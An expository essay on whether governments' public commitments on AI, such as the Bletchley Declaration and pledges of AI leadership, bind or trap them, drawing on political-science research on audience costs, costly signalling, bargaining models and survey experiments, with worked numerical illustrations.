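# Whether Public National Commitments on AI Bind Governments or Trap Them

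## What it means for a government to be bound by its own words

A public commitment is a government's public statement about what it will or will not do, whether or not the statement has legal force. Governments have made many about artificial intelligence (AI), declaring that advanced systems could be dangerous, promising to cooperate on the risks, and promising their own citizens that their country will stay ahead. Political scientists who study diplomacy and war have studied for decades when such statements limit what a government does later. Most of their evidence comes from military crises and alliances, so applying it to AI takes some care.

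American pledges to lead in AI have lasted longer than the American pledge to cooperate on it internationally. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Fifteen months later, under a new president, the United States declined to sign the joint statement of the Paris AI summit. Donald Trump pledged American leadership in AI by executive order in 2019, and Joe Biden's administration repeated the pledge. Trump's second administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) criticised the plan only for lacking geopolitical perspective.

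Every president since 2019 has probably wanted the United States to lead in AI, so they had reason to pursue that goal even without the promise. The two examples therefore can't show that governments break promises of restraint but keep promises of ambition. A commitment *binds* when it makes a government keep to restraint or cooperation that it would otherwise have dropped. Showing this requires knowing what the government would have done without the promise, which is much harder than checking whether its deeds match its words.

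### Treaties, laws and declarations

A treaty creates duties between states under international law. A state that breaks one may owe the others reparation, and they may take countermeasures, though no world government enforces either. Within a country, courts apply domestic law to officials and companies until the legislature changes it. A political declaration such as Bletchley creates neither kind of legal obligation. The lawyer Oscar Schachter explained in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977) that if a state ignores a nonbinding agreement, the other signatories have no claim to reparation and no court to go to.

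Officials use different vocabulary for binding and non-binding texts. The US government's *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, a 2025 submission to the United Nations' International Law Commission, reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "affirm" and "resolve". The opening lines of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* state that military AI "must" comply with international law, which already applied to the states behind the declaration, and that it "can and should" be ethical and responsible, which was new.

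Schachter gave two reasons for making a promise that no court can enforce. Inside a government, the promise serves as an instruction to officials to adjust their practice. Outside, it gives the other parties standing to complain about conduct that was previously the state's own business. Speaking of non-binding undertakings in the Sinai, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told senators in 1975 that the United States was not "morally or politically free to act as if they did not exist". He added that they engaged American good faith only for as long as the circumstances behind them lasted.

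Such promises can last for years. In 1908 Japan agreed informally to restrict the emigration of labourers, and the United States agreed in return not to pass discriminatory laws against the Japanese. The arrangement held until 1924, when Congress broke it by passing an immigration law, as it was legally free to do.

Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) collected more than three thousand non-binding American agreements for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* and interviewed the officials who handle them. They concluded that treaties and declarations differ less than they appear to, because states comply with both out of self-interest, reciprocity and concern for their reputation. They still found binding agreements "stickier", because a legislature's debate and approval show foreign partners how broad the support for a treaty is, and officials expect more damage to their reputation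 from breaking one. Vladimir Putin evidently agreed, since he insisted on a legal document when George W. Bush offered him a non-binding deal on weapons reductions.

Commitments that are easy to make are also easy to abandon. Barack Obama's administration made the Iran nuclear deal and its emissions pledge under the Paris climate agreement non-binding because it could not get them through Congress. His successor abandoned both, also without needing a vote in Congress.

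### Three ways to pay for a broken promise

If courts can't punish a government for reneging on a public commitment, something else has to. Researchers have focused on three possibilities.

One thing that can bind a government to its word is punishment at home. An audience cost is the loss a leader suffers for breaking a promise, beyond any dislike of the new policy itself. Suppose a president promises never to sell a certain chip to a rival and then sells it. If 40 percent of voters would have disapproved of the sale anyway, and 55 percent disapprove once they learn of the broken promise, the audience cost is the extra 15 points. Voters, legislators and journalists can only impose it if they know about the promise. After Bletchley, British ministers publicized the "landmark" declaration in a written statement to the UK Parliament.

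Another is the loss of credibility abroad, or reputation cost. Allies and rivals that see a state break one promise may be less likely to believe the next. The harm depends on how much the state needs them to believe it again. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) observes that states hold each other to account through repeated dealings, and that a country that expected AI to give it overwhelming power might stop caring about those dealings.

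Rhetorical entrapment occurs when a government has professed a principle, an opponent points out that an unwelcome policy follows from it, and the government can't openly oppose the policy without losing its standing. The government then goes along, or at least stops objecting, without the need for an ordinary penalty. A government that has warned the world about catastrophic AI would have trouble arguing in public against testing for catastrophic abilities. But it could praise testing and give the testers no money, and entrapment does little to prevent that sort of evasion.

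### Binding and trapping

How a promise binds a government depends on what it requires. A commitment to restraint requires a government not to do something it could do, such as release an untested model or use a technological lead against a rival. Political scientists call a promise not to harm another state an assurance. A commitment to act requires a government to do something, such as defend an ally. In the military case, a leader who threatens to act and then doesn't is "backing out", and one who promises to stay out and then intervenes is "backing in". A pledge to lead is vaguer than either kind of commitment because it usually has no deadline or agreed measure, so a government can always dispute that it has fallen behind.

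These promises can also work against each other. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) finds that states seeking to reassure try to show that their goals are compatible with the other side's, while states that are bargaining exaggerate how incompatible the goals are to gain leverage. A government that tells its voters it will dominate AI and tells its rivals they have nothing to fear is trying to do both at once, and each audience can hear what it tells the other.

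A commitment *traps* when it keeps a government on a course it would now be better off leaving, or restrains it while its rivals are unrestrained. The same mechanism can bind or trap. Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose between testing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) before release and skipping the tests to save time. Each values the outcome at 3 if both test, 2 if neither does, 4 if it alone skips, and 1 if it alone tests. Without promises both skip, because skipping is better for each whatever the other does. Now suppose both promise to test, and breaking the promise lowers the outcome's value by 1.5 for any government whose audience will punish the breach.

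| Whose audience punishes a broken promise | What the governments do | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both skip | 2 | 2 |
| Both | Both test | 3 | 3 |
| Only A's | A tests, B skips | 1 | 4 |

In the second row, the penalty for breaking its promise binds A, and both sides gain. In the third row, A faces the same penalty and ends up worse off than if nobody had promised anything. It still keeps its word, because that gives it 1, while skipping would leave it with 0.5 after the penalty. The numbers are invented, but in general, whether A's promise is a bind or a trap depends on B.

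Evidence from military disputes also shows both a benefit and a drawback of audience costs. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, fitted a model to monthly records of disputes between states from 1993 to 2007. In 78 percent of directed pairs of countries (A facing B and B facing A count separately), higher audience costs helped a country stand firm and pushed its opponent to back down. But in 81 percent of the pairs, they also made a country more inclined to start disputes. These are estimates from a model, and AI summits differ greatly from border clashes. Still, a government that can't easily retreat may become more likely to start disputes as well as easier to believe.

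### Tying hands and sinking costs

The idea that a government can bind itself is older than the term "audience cost". In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked how the United States could make anyone believe it would risk nuclear war for an ally. He answered that a state could make retreat impossible or ruinous, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of making a promise or threat believable, which he called tying hands and sinking costs.

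Let *K* be what a government gets from keeping its promise and *D* what it gets from dropping it, and suppose that *D* is larger than *K* when the government is tempted to break the promise.

- **Tying hands** attaches a loss, *a*, to dropping the promise. The government now compares *K* with *D* − *a*, and keeps its word if *a* is larger than *D* − *K*. If it keeps its word, it never pays *a*.
- **Sinking costs** means spending some amount, *s*, at the outset, whatever happens later. The government then compares *K* − *s* with *D* − *s*. The *s* cancels, so the later choice is the same as before.

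A pure sunk cost therefore can't bind anyone, but it can be informative, because a government that didn't care about something would be unlikely to spend heavily on it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats this as the difference between commitment and signalling. Real cases mix the two. Mobilising troops costs money immediately, but it also improves the odds in a war and publicly ties the leader to the threat.

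In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, meaning they never create these costs and then fail to respond to a challenge. They also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands carries a greater risk of war. Fearon himself noted that the first result is puzzling, because the reasoning behind it plainly doesn't hold in every real case.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, goes further and disputes that states tie their hands at all. Drawing mainly on Cold War crises, Reiter argues that leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war and so make flexible commitments with a way out. AI promises seem to have taken this form so far. At Bletchley, governments chose the kind of text that is easiest to abandon, then added more ways out by resolving to act "as appropriate" and noting that their approaches might differ with national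 circumstances.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) expands Fearon's two categories to four by asking whether a government bears a cost now or later, and whether that cost depends on what it goes on to do. Installment costs are future costs that the government will bear regardless, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are borne now, but the government can recoup them by keeping its word. Quek tested all four types in experiments on how credible people found a signal. Every type raised credibility when the cost was high, but when it was low, only reducible costs did better than a signal that cost nothing. If governments judge each other as Quek's participants judged signals, a pledge that would be only mildly embarrassing to break is about as credible as one with no cost attached.

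*Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was the first substantial attempt to apply this scheme to AI. It sorted possible AI policies by Quek's four types. The brief is now dated, because it came out in October 2023, weeks before the Bletchley summit, when nobody could yet check how governments would treat their summit promises.

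| Type of cost | When the government pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only if it reneges | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Licensing and registration rules, testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Sustained verification, accounting for AI chips in data centres |
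| Reducible | Now | Yes, recouped over time | Investment in more interpretable models |

CSET defined a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. That definition fits the policy statements in the table's first row well but the testing facilities in the second row badly, because a government that has built a facility has spent the money whether or not it ever tests anything. However, a policy statement binds a government only if somebody will punish the government for abandoning it, and including policy statements in the table assumes that somebody will.

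The brief was more cautious about side effects. Private companies lead the development of AI, so a government may be making promises about systems it doesn't build. Some signals also created risks their senders didn't intend. By championing "democratic AI", meaning AI designed around civil liberties and privacy, Washington risked friction with partners who did not share those values. It also risked rhetorical entrapment, since it could be charged with hypocrisy when it fell short of those values itself.

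### Four questions to ask of an AI promise

1. **How precise was the promise?** A government can hardly be caught breaking a promise to act "as appropriate". Wording also affects the penalty. In research on American presidents, Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that the size of the audience cost depended on the language the president chose, even before any fighting began.

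2. **Who could punish a breach?** The answer has to be someone who knows about the promise, minds when the government breaks it, and can do something about it. In the United States the first of these has become easier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department must now send Congress the text of non-binding instruments likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, and must publish most of them. The published ones include a multilateral understanding on military AI. Instruments concluded under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt, however, and much of the AI that worries rivals would fall there.

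3. **Did policy later move against it?** Consistency proves little, as the leadership pledges show, because the government may have wanted the policy anyway. An apparent breach also needs a second look. Kissinger's condition about changed circumstances gives any government a ready defence, and a new administration may say that it never made the promise.

4. **What did that cost?** The cost has to come from the broken word, separately from anger at the new policy, and it may fall on someone other than the person who broke it. A president who drops a predecessor's pledge might even gain votes at home while the country loses some credit abroad. If a government clearly breaks a precise promise in front of people able to punish it, and nothing happens, the promise was not binding it.

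## How a public pledge changes a negotiation

When a government would suffer for breaking a public pledge, the governments it negotiates with can see this and bargain accordingly. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why a negotiator might create such a penalty on purpose. In its example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit does little good, because the seller knows it isn't true. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. His limit is now truly $16,000, and the seller, who knows about the bet, can accept that or lose the sale.

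Governments rarely place bets of this kind, but they can stake their reputations. Schelling suggested that negotiators often make public statements before international talks to stir up opinion at home that will tolerate no concession. If they can "arrange to be charged with appeasement for every small concession", they can truthfully tell the other side that they cannot give way.

A public pledge works as a bargaining tactic only under certain conditions. The other side has to know about the pledge before it makes one of its own, because two incompatible pledges produce deadlock. The audience at home has to learn both what its government demanded and what it accepted, so a government whose rival has a vocal public may insist on secret talks. The wording also has to be clear enough for people to recognise a concession. Schelling pointed out that an opponent may try to muddle a pledge, for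 instance by showing that "proportionate contributions" has several meanings, until nobody can say whether the government has kept it. If the government has already decided to back down, the opponent may help by suggesting an interpretation under which it has kept its pledge.

### Dividing a hundred points

The political scientists Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar put Schelling's argument into a formal model in 2005. In their model, two negotiators can each make a public demand before the talks, and each suffers politically at home for accepting less. The following illustration uses invented numbers and a simpler set-up than theirs to show how their main results arise.

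Two states, A and B, have 100 points to divide, and each gets 20 if the talks fail. Under a standard bargaining rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash, they settle on the split that maximizes the product of their gains over those 20 points. Without pledges, that split is 50–50, and each gains 30.

Now A pledges to its public that it will get at least 60, and it loses one extra point for every point it falls short. A 50–50 split is worth 40 to A after the penalty, so A gains 20 and B gains 30, with a product of 600. In a 60–40 split, A gains 40 and B gains 20, with a product of 800, the highest of any split. The pledge has moved ten points from B to A, and A incurs no penalty.

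If B makes the same pledge, no split lets both keep their promises. They go back to 50–50, but each is ten points short of what it promised, so the deal is worth 40 to each. Without the pledges, it would have been worth 50.

If both states pledge 90, no deal is possible. A share of *x* is worth 2*x* − 90 to a state that made this pledge, so each needs at least 55 to match the 20 it would get without an agreement, and they have only 100 to divide. With this penalty, equal pledges allow a deal only if they are no higher than 80, which is 100 minus what each state gets if the talks fail. The more the states would get without an agreement, the smaller the pledges that can prevent one.

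The size of the penalty also matters. The table shows what the outcome is worth to each state, after any penalty, when the pledge is 60.

| Points lost for each point short | Only A pledges | Both pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A 55, B 43 | 45 each |
| 1 | A 60, B 40 | 40 each |
| 2 | A 60, B 40 | 30 each |
| 3 | A 60, B 40 | 20 each, the same as no deal |

With a penalty of half a point, B gets 45 if it answers A's pledge with its own and 43 if it doesn't. A faces the same choice, so both pledge, and each gets less than the 50 it would have had if neither had pledged. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off as a result. Leventoğlu and Tarar found one in their 2005 model when the two negotiators face similar costs for backing down.

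If breaking a pledge carries a penalty of one point for each point conceded, B neither gains nor loses by answering A's pledge of 60 with its own. If the penalty is two points, B does better to accept the 60–40 split, so each side tries to pledge first. Above three points, no deal is worth signing once both sides have pledged 60.

One side gains an advantage when the penalties for falling short of a pledge are unequal. If A loses two points for each point it falls short and B loses half a point, and both pledge 60, they settle at about 57–43. After penalties, A gets 50 and B gets 35, though B would have got 40 by making no pledge.

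Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, applied the idea to crises where failed talks can mean war. The states in their model have complete information about each other, so the opponent learns nothing new from a pledge. A pledge still gives leverage, but war becomes possible when both sides use it. In the illustration, the 20 points would be the value of fighting, and the pledges of 90 would lead to war despite complete information. A promise to keep talks secret can therefore help both sides, even when neither has private information.

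The illustration depends heavily on the assumption that A is penalized for accepting a poor deal but not for coming home without one. Suppose A's public counts failure as falling short too, so that A's 20 points without a deal come with a penalty of 40. A now badly needs an agreement, and the split returns to 50–50, which is worth 40 to A after the penalty. That leaves A ten points worse off than if it had made no pledge. So a government that has promised never to sign a bad agreement is in a strong position, but one that has promised to bring home an agreement on certain terms may have weakened its position.

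### Costs that grow as a dispute goes on

The pledge discussed so far is a single statement made before the talks. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which backing down does a state more damage the longer the crisis lasts. Two states want the same prize and cannot divide it. At every moment, each may escalate, back down or attack. If either attacks, both suffer losses from war. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the state that backed down incurs an audience cost, which grows from the time the dispute becomes public.

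Suppose each side would lose 30 in a war. A's audience cost rises by 10 a week and B's by 5. After three weeks, A would lose as much by retreating as by fighting, and from then on it won't retreat. B reaches that point only after six weeks. Özyurt (2014) analyzed this case in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, assuming that each state knows the other would back down if that were the better option. B can see that A will prefer war to retreat by week three, and that waiting until then would only raise the audience cost of its own retreat, so it gives up immediately. A gets the prize without escalation because its public would have punished a retreat more harshly.

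In Fearon's full model, each leader knows how much a war would harm his own side but can only guess how much it would harm the other. Each therefore has a reason to hold out for a while in case the other gives way. Leaders whose side would be badly harmed back down early, so the longer a crisis lasts, the more likely it is that the remaining leaders intend to fight. Eventually the crisis reaches a point after which neither side will back down, and attacking becomes rational. The growing penalty for backing down helps states learn about each other, but it also makes them unwilling to retreat.

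Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Publicly known differences in military strength have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because states have already considered them in deciding whether to start it. Fearon thought democracies had stronger domestic audiences than dictatorships, and expected them to signal their intentions more credibly.

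Özyurt showed that Fearon's conclusions depend heavily on how he described resolve. In Fearon's game, a leader refuses to retreat only because he would lose little by going to war. Özyurt instead assumed that some leaders will never retreat whatever the stakes, perhaps because they are sure their legislature would reject a concession, and that other leaders can bluff by imitating them. A bluffing state will keep waiting only if its rival is likely enough to quit soon. The state with the harsher audience loses more by waiting, so its rival must quit at a faster rate. If that rival is still holding out after a few weeks, this is strong evidence that it will never retreat. The state with the milder audience therefore earns a reputation for resolve more quickly.

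Whether this outweighs Fearon's effect depends on the stakes. In Özyurt's game, the harsher audience becomes a disadvantage when the probability that a leader is stubborn exceeds the prize's value divided by the sum of that value and the cost of war. If the prize is worth 100 and war costs 30, that probability must be above 77 percent. If the prize is worth 30, it must be above 50 percent. A government in a minor dispute with a rival known for stubbornness may therefore do worse if it has stirred up its public.

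Both games also assume that one side wins the whole prize. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, objected that most things states quarrel over, such as territory, can in principle be divided. A leader who can give up a part can compromise in ways that Fearon's leaders cannot. Much of what governments dispute in AI can also be divided. For example, an export licence can cover some chips and exclude others.

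### Promises to hold back

Pledges of restraint can help both states, unlike pledges to win a larger share, which can help one state only by hurting the other. In a second invented case, two states choose between racing to build more powerful AI and holding back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A state that breaks a pledge of restraint loses 2.5.

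The outcomes follow the same pattern as in the earlier testing example. Both race if neither pledges, and both hold back if both pledge. If only A pledges, A gets 0 and B gets 5.

The obvious remedy is for A to promise restraint only as long as B shows it too. A then faces the penalty if it races while B holds back, but not if it races in response to B. The effect of this pledge depends on whether A can see what B is doing.

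| Pledges | What happens | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, unconditional | A holds back, B races | 0 | 5 |
| A alone, conditional, and A can't see B's choice in time | Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A alone, conditional, and A sees B's choice before making its own | Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both, conditional, neither sees the other's choice in time | Both hold back or both race | 3 or 1 | 3 or 1 |

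When A can't see B's choice before acting, the condition only protects A from exploitation, because B would race whatever A did, and A knows it. When A can see, B knows that A will match its choice, so B restrains and gets 3 instead of 1. Schelling likewise concluded that in games of this type, one reliable promise is enough if the other party moves first, but both parties need to be able to promise if they must move at once.

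When neither state can see what the other is doing, two conditional pledges are less secure than two unconditional ones, because each state will hold back only if it thinks the other probably will. With these numbers, it must think the chance is at least two in three. A penalty of 4 for an unprovoked breach would lower that threshold to one in three, so the heavier the penalty, the less trust the states need. The condition removes the risk of exploitation, but it also allows mutual suspicion to start a race.

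The example also assumes that A would want to race if B did. But if a race by both carried a high risk of disaster and were worth −1 to A, A would rather hold back and take 0, and B, expecting this, would race. To prevent that, A would have to attach a penalty to its own failure to respond, as well as to an unprovoked breach. Schelling described this kind of conditional commitment as both a promise and a threat, since whoever makes it must be ready to act against their own preference whatever the other side does. The condition depends on each side being able to hurt the other, so a promise of restraint from a dominant AI power raises separate problems.

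All of this requires governments to know whether the condition holds. In Schelling's example, a country agrees to stimulate its exports "as much as possible", and no one can measure whether it has. His answer was to write the bargain in terms of something visible, even if the parties care more about something else. For AI, that might mean counting the chips in a data centre, since nobody abroad can measure how cautious its engineers are.

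Schelling also advised splitting a large promise into small ones. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both be tempted to cheat. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one payment at a time, and each has a reason to protect the growing trust. This approach would suit promises to share test results better than a promise never to build some kind of system, because results can be shared a few at a time.

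### Why voters would punish at all

Each of these results takes the penalty as given. Fearon defended this assumption by arguing that citizens expect a leader to uphold national honour. But a voter might be relieved that the leader avoided a war, or might think the bluff was worth trying. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, asked when voters who think ahead would carry out the punishment.

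If a leader and the voters want exactly the same things, the leader takes only the risks they would take in his place and bluffs only when they would. If he backs down, they have no reason to replace him, even if they know less than he does. They may wish they could threaten to replace him, since the threat would have strengthened his position abroad, but they gain nothing by carrying it out once the crisis is over. A foreign government can work this out and will disregard the threat.

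The penalty can survive if the leader and the public have different aims, but only if voters mind a retreat more than the leader does. Otherwise, he would have backed down sooner to avoid the penalty. Slantchev thought voters rarely mind more, because during a crisis the public more often opposes the use of force than demands it. One possible exception was a wave of anti-Japanese demonstrations in China, which Beijing might have tolerated to show Tokyo that it had little room to give way. But Slantchev doubted that a government wary of its own people would let the protests continue for long.

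The more promising explanation is that the leader knows things that voters don't. In Slantchev's account, voters forgive honest mistakes but punish a leader when they infer that he did something they wouldn't have wanted if they had known what he knew. The audience cost is the fall in his chance of staying in office. An earlier model in Smith (1998), *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, relied on competence. Able leaders make threats and carry them out, so one who backs down looks incompetent. Slantchev objected that in Smith's model no leader who expects to retreat ever makes a threat, so voters never see a leader back down, and Smith had to assume how they would interpret it.

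Voters can't infer anything unless someone informs them. In Slantchev's model, the leader and the opposition both have political reasons to shade the truth. If voters hear only from them, audience costs arise only in some regimes between dictatorship and democracy. In a dictatorship, opponents who risk prison for speaking out may stay silent however badly the leader has behaved. Democratic opponents can criticise without penalty, so they may do so even when the leader has behaved well, and voters learn little from the opposition in either case.

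A free press changes the result, because voters can learn even from patchy and somewhat biased reporting as long as politicians can't easily control it. Audience costs therefore depend on how well a country protects its media, whereas Fearon's successors often assumed that they simply rise as a country becomes more democratic. Press scrutiny is hard to achieve for promises about AI, because the facts that would reveal a breach are often held inside companies or classified programmes. If journalists can't get at those facts, the voters in Slantchev's model can't learn of the breach or punish it.

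*Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* (Ashworth and Ramsay, 2024) models the re-election rule voters would choose if they could set it before a crisis. The best rule always gives a leader who starts a crisis and backs down a worse chance of re-election than one who leaves things alone. Without this penalty, leaders would start crises on weak grounds, hoping that the other side would offer concessions. Experiments can test whether actual voters behave this way.

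### When a smaller penalty is better

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, September 2026) models a defender that holds something a challenger may try to take. The defender privately learns whether it cares enough to fight. Before the challenger decides whether to try, the defender can either spend money to show resolve or create an audience cost for backing down.

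An audience cost can be so large that even an unresolved defender would rather fight than retreat. This deters every challenger that can be deterred, but if a challenger can't be, the defender fights a war it would otherwise have avoided by retreating. A large cost can also keep an unresolved defender from making the threat in the first place. Then only resolved defenders make threats, challengers believe them, and no defender incurs the cost.

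If the audience cost is too small to do either, defenders unwilling to fight bluff. Challengers suspect this and sometimes test the threat, and some of them face a defender that is willing to fight. Wars are then more frequent than if the defender had spent money to show its resolve. A defender can therefore be better off if the largest audience cost it could create is smaller.

For states with small audience costs, Sawada and colleagues propose a different kind of commitment. Before the defending state knows how much it will care about a dispute, it adopts a rule that fixes which visible action it will take if it turns out to be resolved and which if it doesn't. It remains free to fight or back down. Because the rule settles what each action means, the action can place little burden on the state, as long as the challenger can tell it apart from doing nothing. If a state is usually resolved,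 the least burdensome rule has it do nothing when it is resolved and take the burdensome action when it isn't. This approach leaves the defender better off than small audience costs do and leads to fewer wars, although large audience costs would serve the defender better still.

This works only if the state cannot override its own rule, since a government without resolve would want to send the same signal as a resolved one when the time came. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws or automated systems as safeguards. They cite a partial precedent in DEFCON, the American scale of military alert levels, which ties threat levels to costly measures planned in advance. A comparable rule for AI might be a statute requiring a government to publish the results of certain safety tests whether or not they suited it. An ordinary summit pledge, by contrast, lets the government decide each time what to disclose.

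Sawada and colleagues find a good deal of evidence that ordinary audience costs exist, but much thinner evidence that they are typically large enough to bind a government.

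## Whether voters punish leaders who break their word

The bargaining models depend on voters being willing to punish a broken promise, which is hard to test with historical cases. A president who expects voters to punish a retreat harshly will avoid making the threat. The cases in which the penalty would have been largest therefore never happen, and historians can study only the retreats of leaders who thought they could withstand the penalty. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz raised this problem in 2001. Researchers have since turned to survey experiments, in which they describe an invented crisis to members of the public and vary what the president said beforehand.

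*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence on this question, using a survey experiment. In 2004, 1,127 American adults read about a country that had sent its army into a neighbouring one. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and others that he threatened to send troops if the attack continued. In both versions the attack continued and the president did nothing.

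Both groups were therefore judging the same inaction. In either version, it would disappoint people who wanted the United States to intervene and satisfy those who wanted it to stay out. Because the versions were assigned at random, a gap in approval between the groups has to come from the threat that the president made and then dropped. Approval was 16 percentage points lower for the president who had made the threat.

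Tomz also varied the invader's form of government, its motive, its military strength and the American interests at stake, and the penalty appeared across these conditions. It was larger when the president had made a show of force or otherwise gone beyond words before backing down, and larger among people who were active in politics. When Tomz asked those who disapproved for their reasons, 72 percent cited the president's inconsistency, and most respondents worried about the retreat's effect on the country's reputation. Fewer objected to the dishonesty.

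### Breaking a promise to stay out

The president in Tomz's study failed to do something he had said he would do. A government can also break its word by acting, for example by releasing an AI model it had promised to test first, or by using a lead in AI against a rival after promising not to. Presidents have broken military promises in this way. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln declared that there would be no invasion of the southern states, and within months he ordered an attack in Virginia. Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and then took it in.

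Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, also tested whether voters punish this kind of reversal. They kept Tomz's scenario and much of his wording, but let the president either send troops or not, whatever he had said. They avoided phrases such as "backed down" and "stood firm", which might have pushed people towards one answer. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 respondents online and randomly assigned them to six groups. In two groups the president gave a reason for changing course, and the basic result comes from the other four.

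| What the president said | What he did | Respondents | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 369 | 51% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops ("backing in") | 372 | 41% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | 365 | 53% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out ("backing out") | 372 | 29% |

Levy and colleagues compared presidents who did the same thing after saying different things. Presidents who stayed out were 22 points less popular if they had threatened to intervene (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 30). Presidents who sent troops were 12 points less popular if they had promised to stay out (4 to 19). Voters punished both kinds of inconsistency, but punished backing out of a threat more.

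Once a president has spoken, he must choose between keeping his word and breaking it. After a threat, following through was 24 points more popular than retreating. After a promise to stay out, keeping the promise was only 10 points more popular than breaking it. On these figures, public opinion gives a leader less than half as much reason to keep a promise of restraint as to carry out a threat.

Answers to follow-up questions suggest that this happened even though people noticed the broken promise. In both cases, the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American promises rose by more than 30 points. But backing out also raised the share who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, while backing in raised it by only 8. Respondents also thought that backing in did little damage to the reputation of the United States. Levy and colleagues cautioned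 that respondents may have understood "reputation" mainly as a reputation for toughness, which sending troops hardly damages.

The wording may partly explain the milder punishment. The president had threatened to act if the attack continued, so anyone could see that the threat was not carried out. The promise to stay out had no stated conditions. Levy and colleagues thought that many people probably heard it as a promise to stay out for now, which sending troops later would barely break. They suggested testing responses to a flat promise not to intervene, a promise not to intervene for now, and a promise never to intervene. Most AI pledges are closer to a promise about the present than to a permanent one.

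The sample was also unusual. Respondents came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and 86 percent were under 44, compared with 44 percent of American adults. Levy and colleagues found similar main results in subgroups such as men and women. But all the respondents were American, and they were judging a superpower's decision about a war.

### A result that did not repeat

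*Type II Audience Costs* (Quek 2017) used a similar design and also found that people punish a leader for violating a commitment to peace. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (Takei and Paolino 2022) repeated the experiment of Levy and colleagues in July and August 2021 and again found a penalty for backing out. But a president who promised to stay out and then sent troops got no less support than one who had behaved consistently.

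Takei and Paolino offered two explanations. Scholars may have overstated how much voters care about consistency, or the penalty may depend on the time and the setting. The second is plausible because in the summer of 2021 American troops were leaving Afghanistan after twenty years, and opinions about intervention may well have changed since 2014. In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) still described the evidence on domestic punishment for breaking peaceful commitments as mixed.

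Chance may also have played a part. With about 370 people in each group, as Levy and colleagues had, an experiment would miss a true gap of 12 points only about one time in ten, but would miss a true gap of 6 points more often than not. The failed replication is therefore good evidence against a large and stable penalty for backing in, but weak evidence against a small one. Even a small penalty is discouraging for anyone hoping that voters will hold a government to a promise of restraint, because in the models where promises bind, the penalty must exceed what the government gains by reneging.

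### What voters are punishing

The design Tomz introduced compares a president who threatened and backed down with one who never threatened, so it cannot separate disapproval of the inconsistency from disapproval of the threat itself. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that some people do disapprove of the threat, and they called this penalty a belligerence cost. A voter who opposes military adventures may be angry that the president threatened war and relieved when he dropped the threat, but the standard comparison counts that anger as punishment for inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger's own experiment separated the two penalties, and they concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about consistency. The mix of penalties also depended on voters' outlook, so two presidents with different supporters could lose approval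 for the same retreat for different reasons.

The four groups in the table allow a rough version of this split, though Levy and colleagues did not calculate it. Let *b* be the points a president loses for making a threat rather than a promise to stay out, and *i* the points he loses for breaking his word in either direction.

- Among presidents who stayed out, the one who had threatened loses both penalties, so *i* + *b* = 22.
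- Among presidents who sent troops, the one who had promised to stay out loses *i* and the one who had threatened loses *b*. The gap between them is *i* − *b* = 12.

This gives *i* = 17 for inconsistency and *b* = 5 for the threat, so inconsistency would account for about three quarters of the penalty for backing out. The result would also mean that people minded a broken promise of restraint just as much as a broken threat, and that backing in only seemed to bring a smaller penalty because the president used for comparison had made an unpopular threat.

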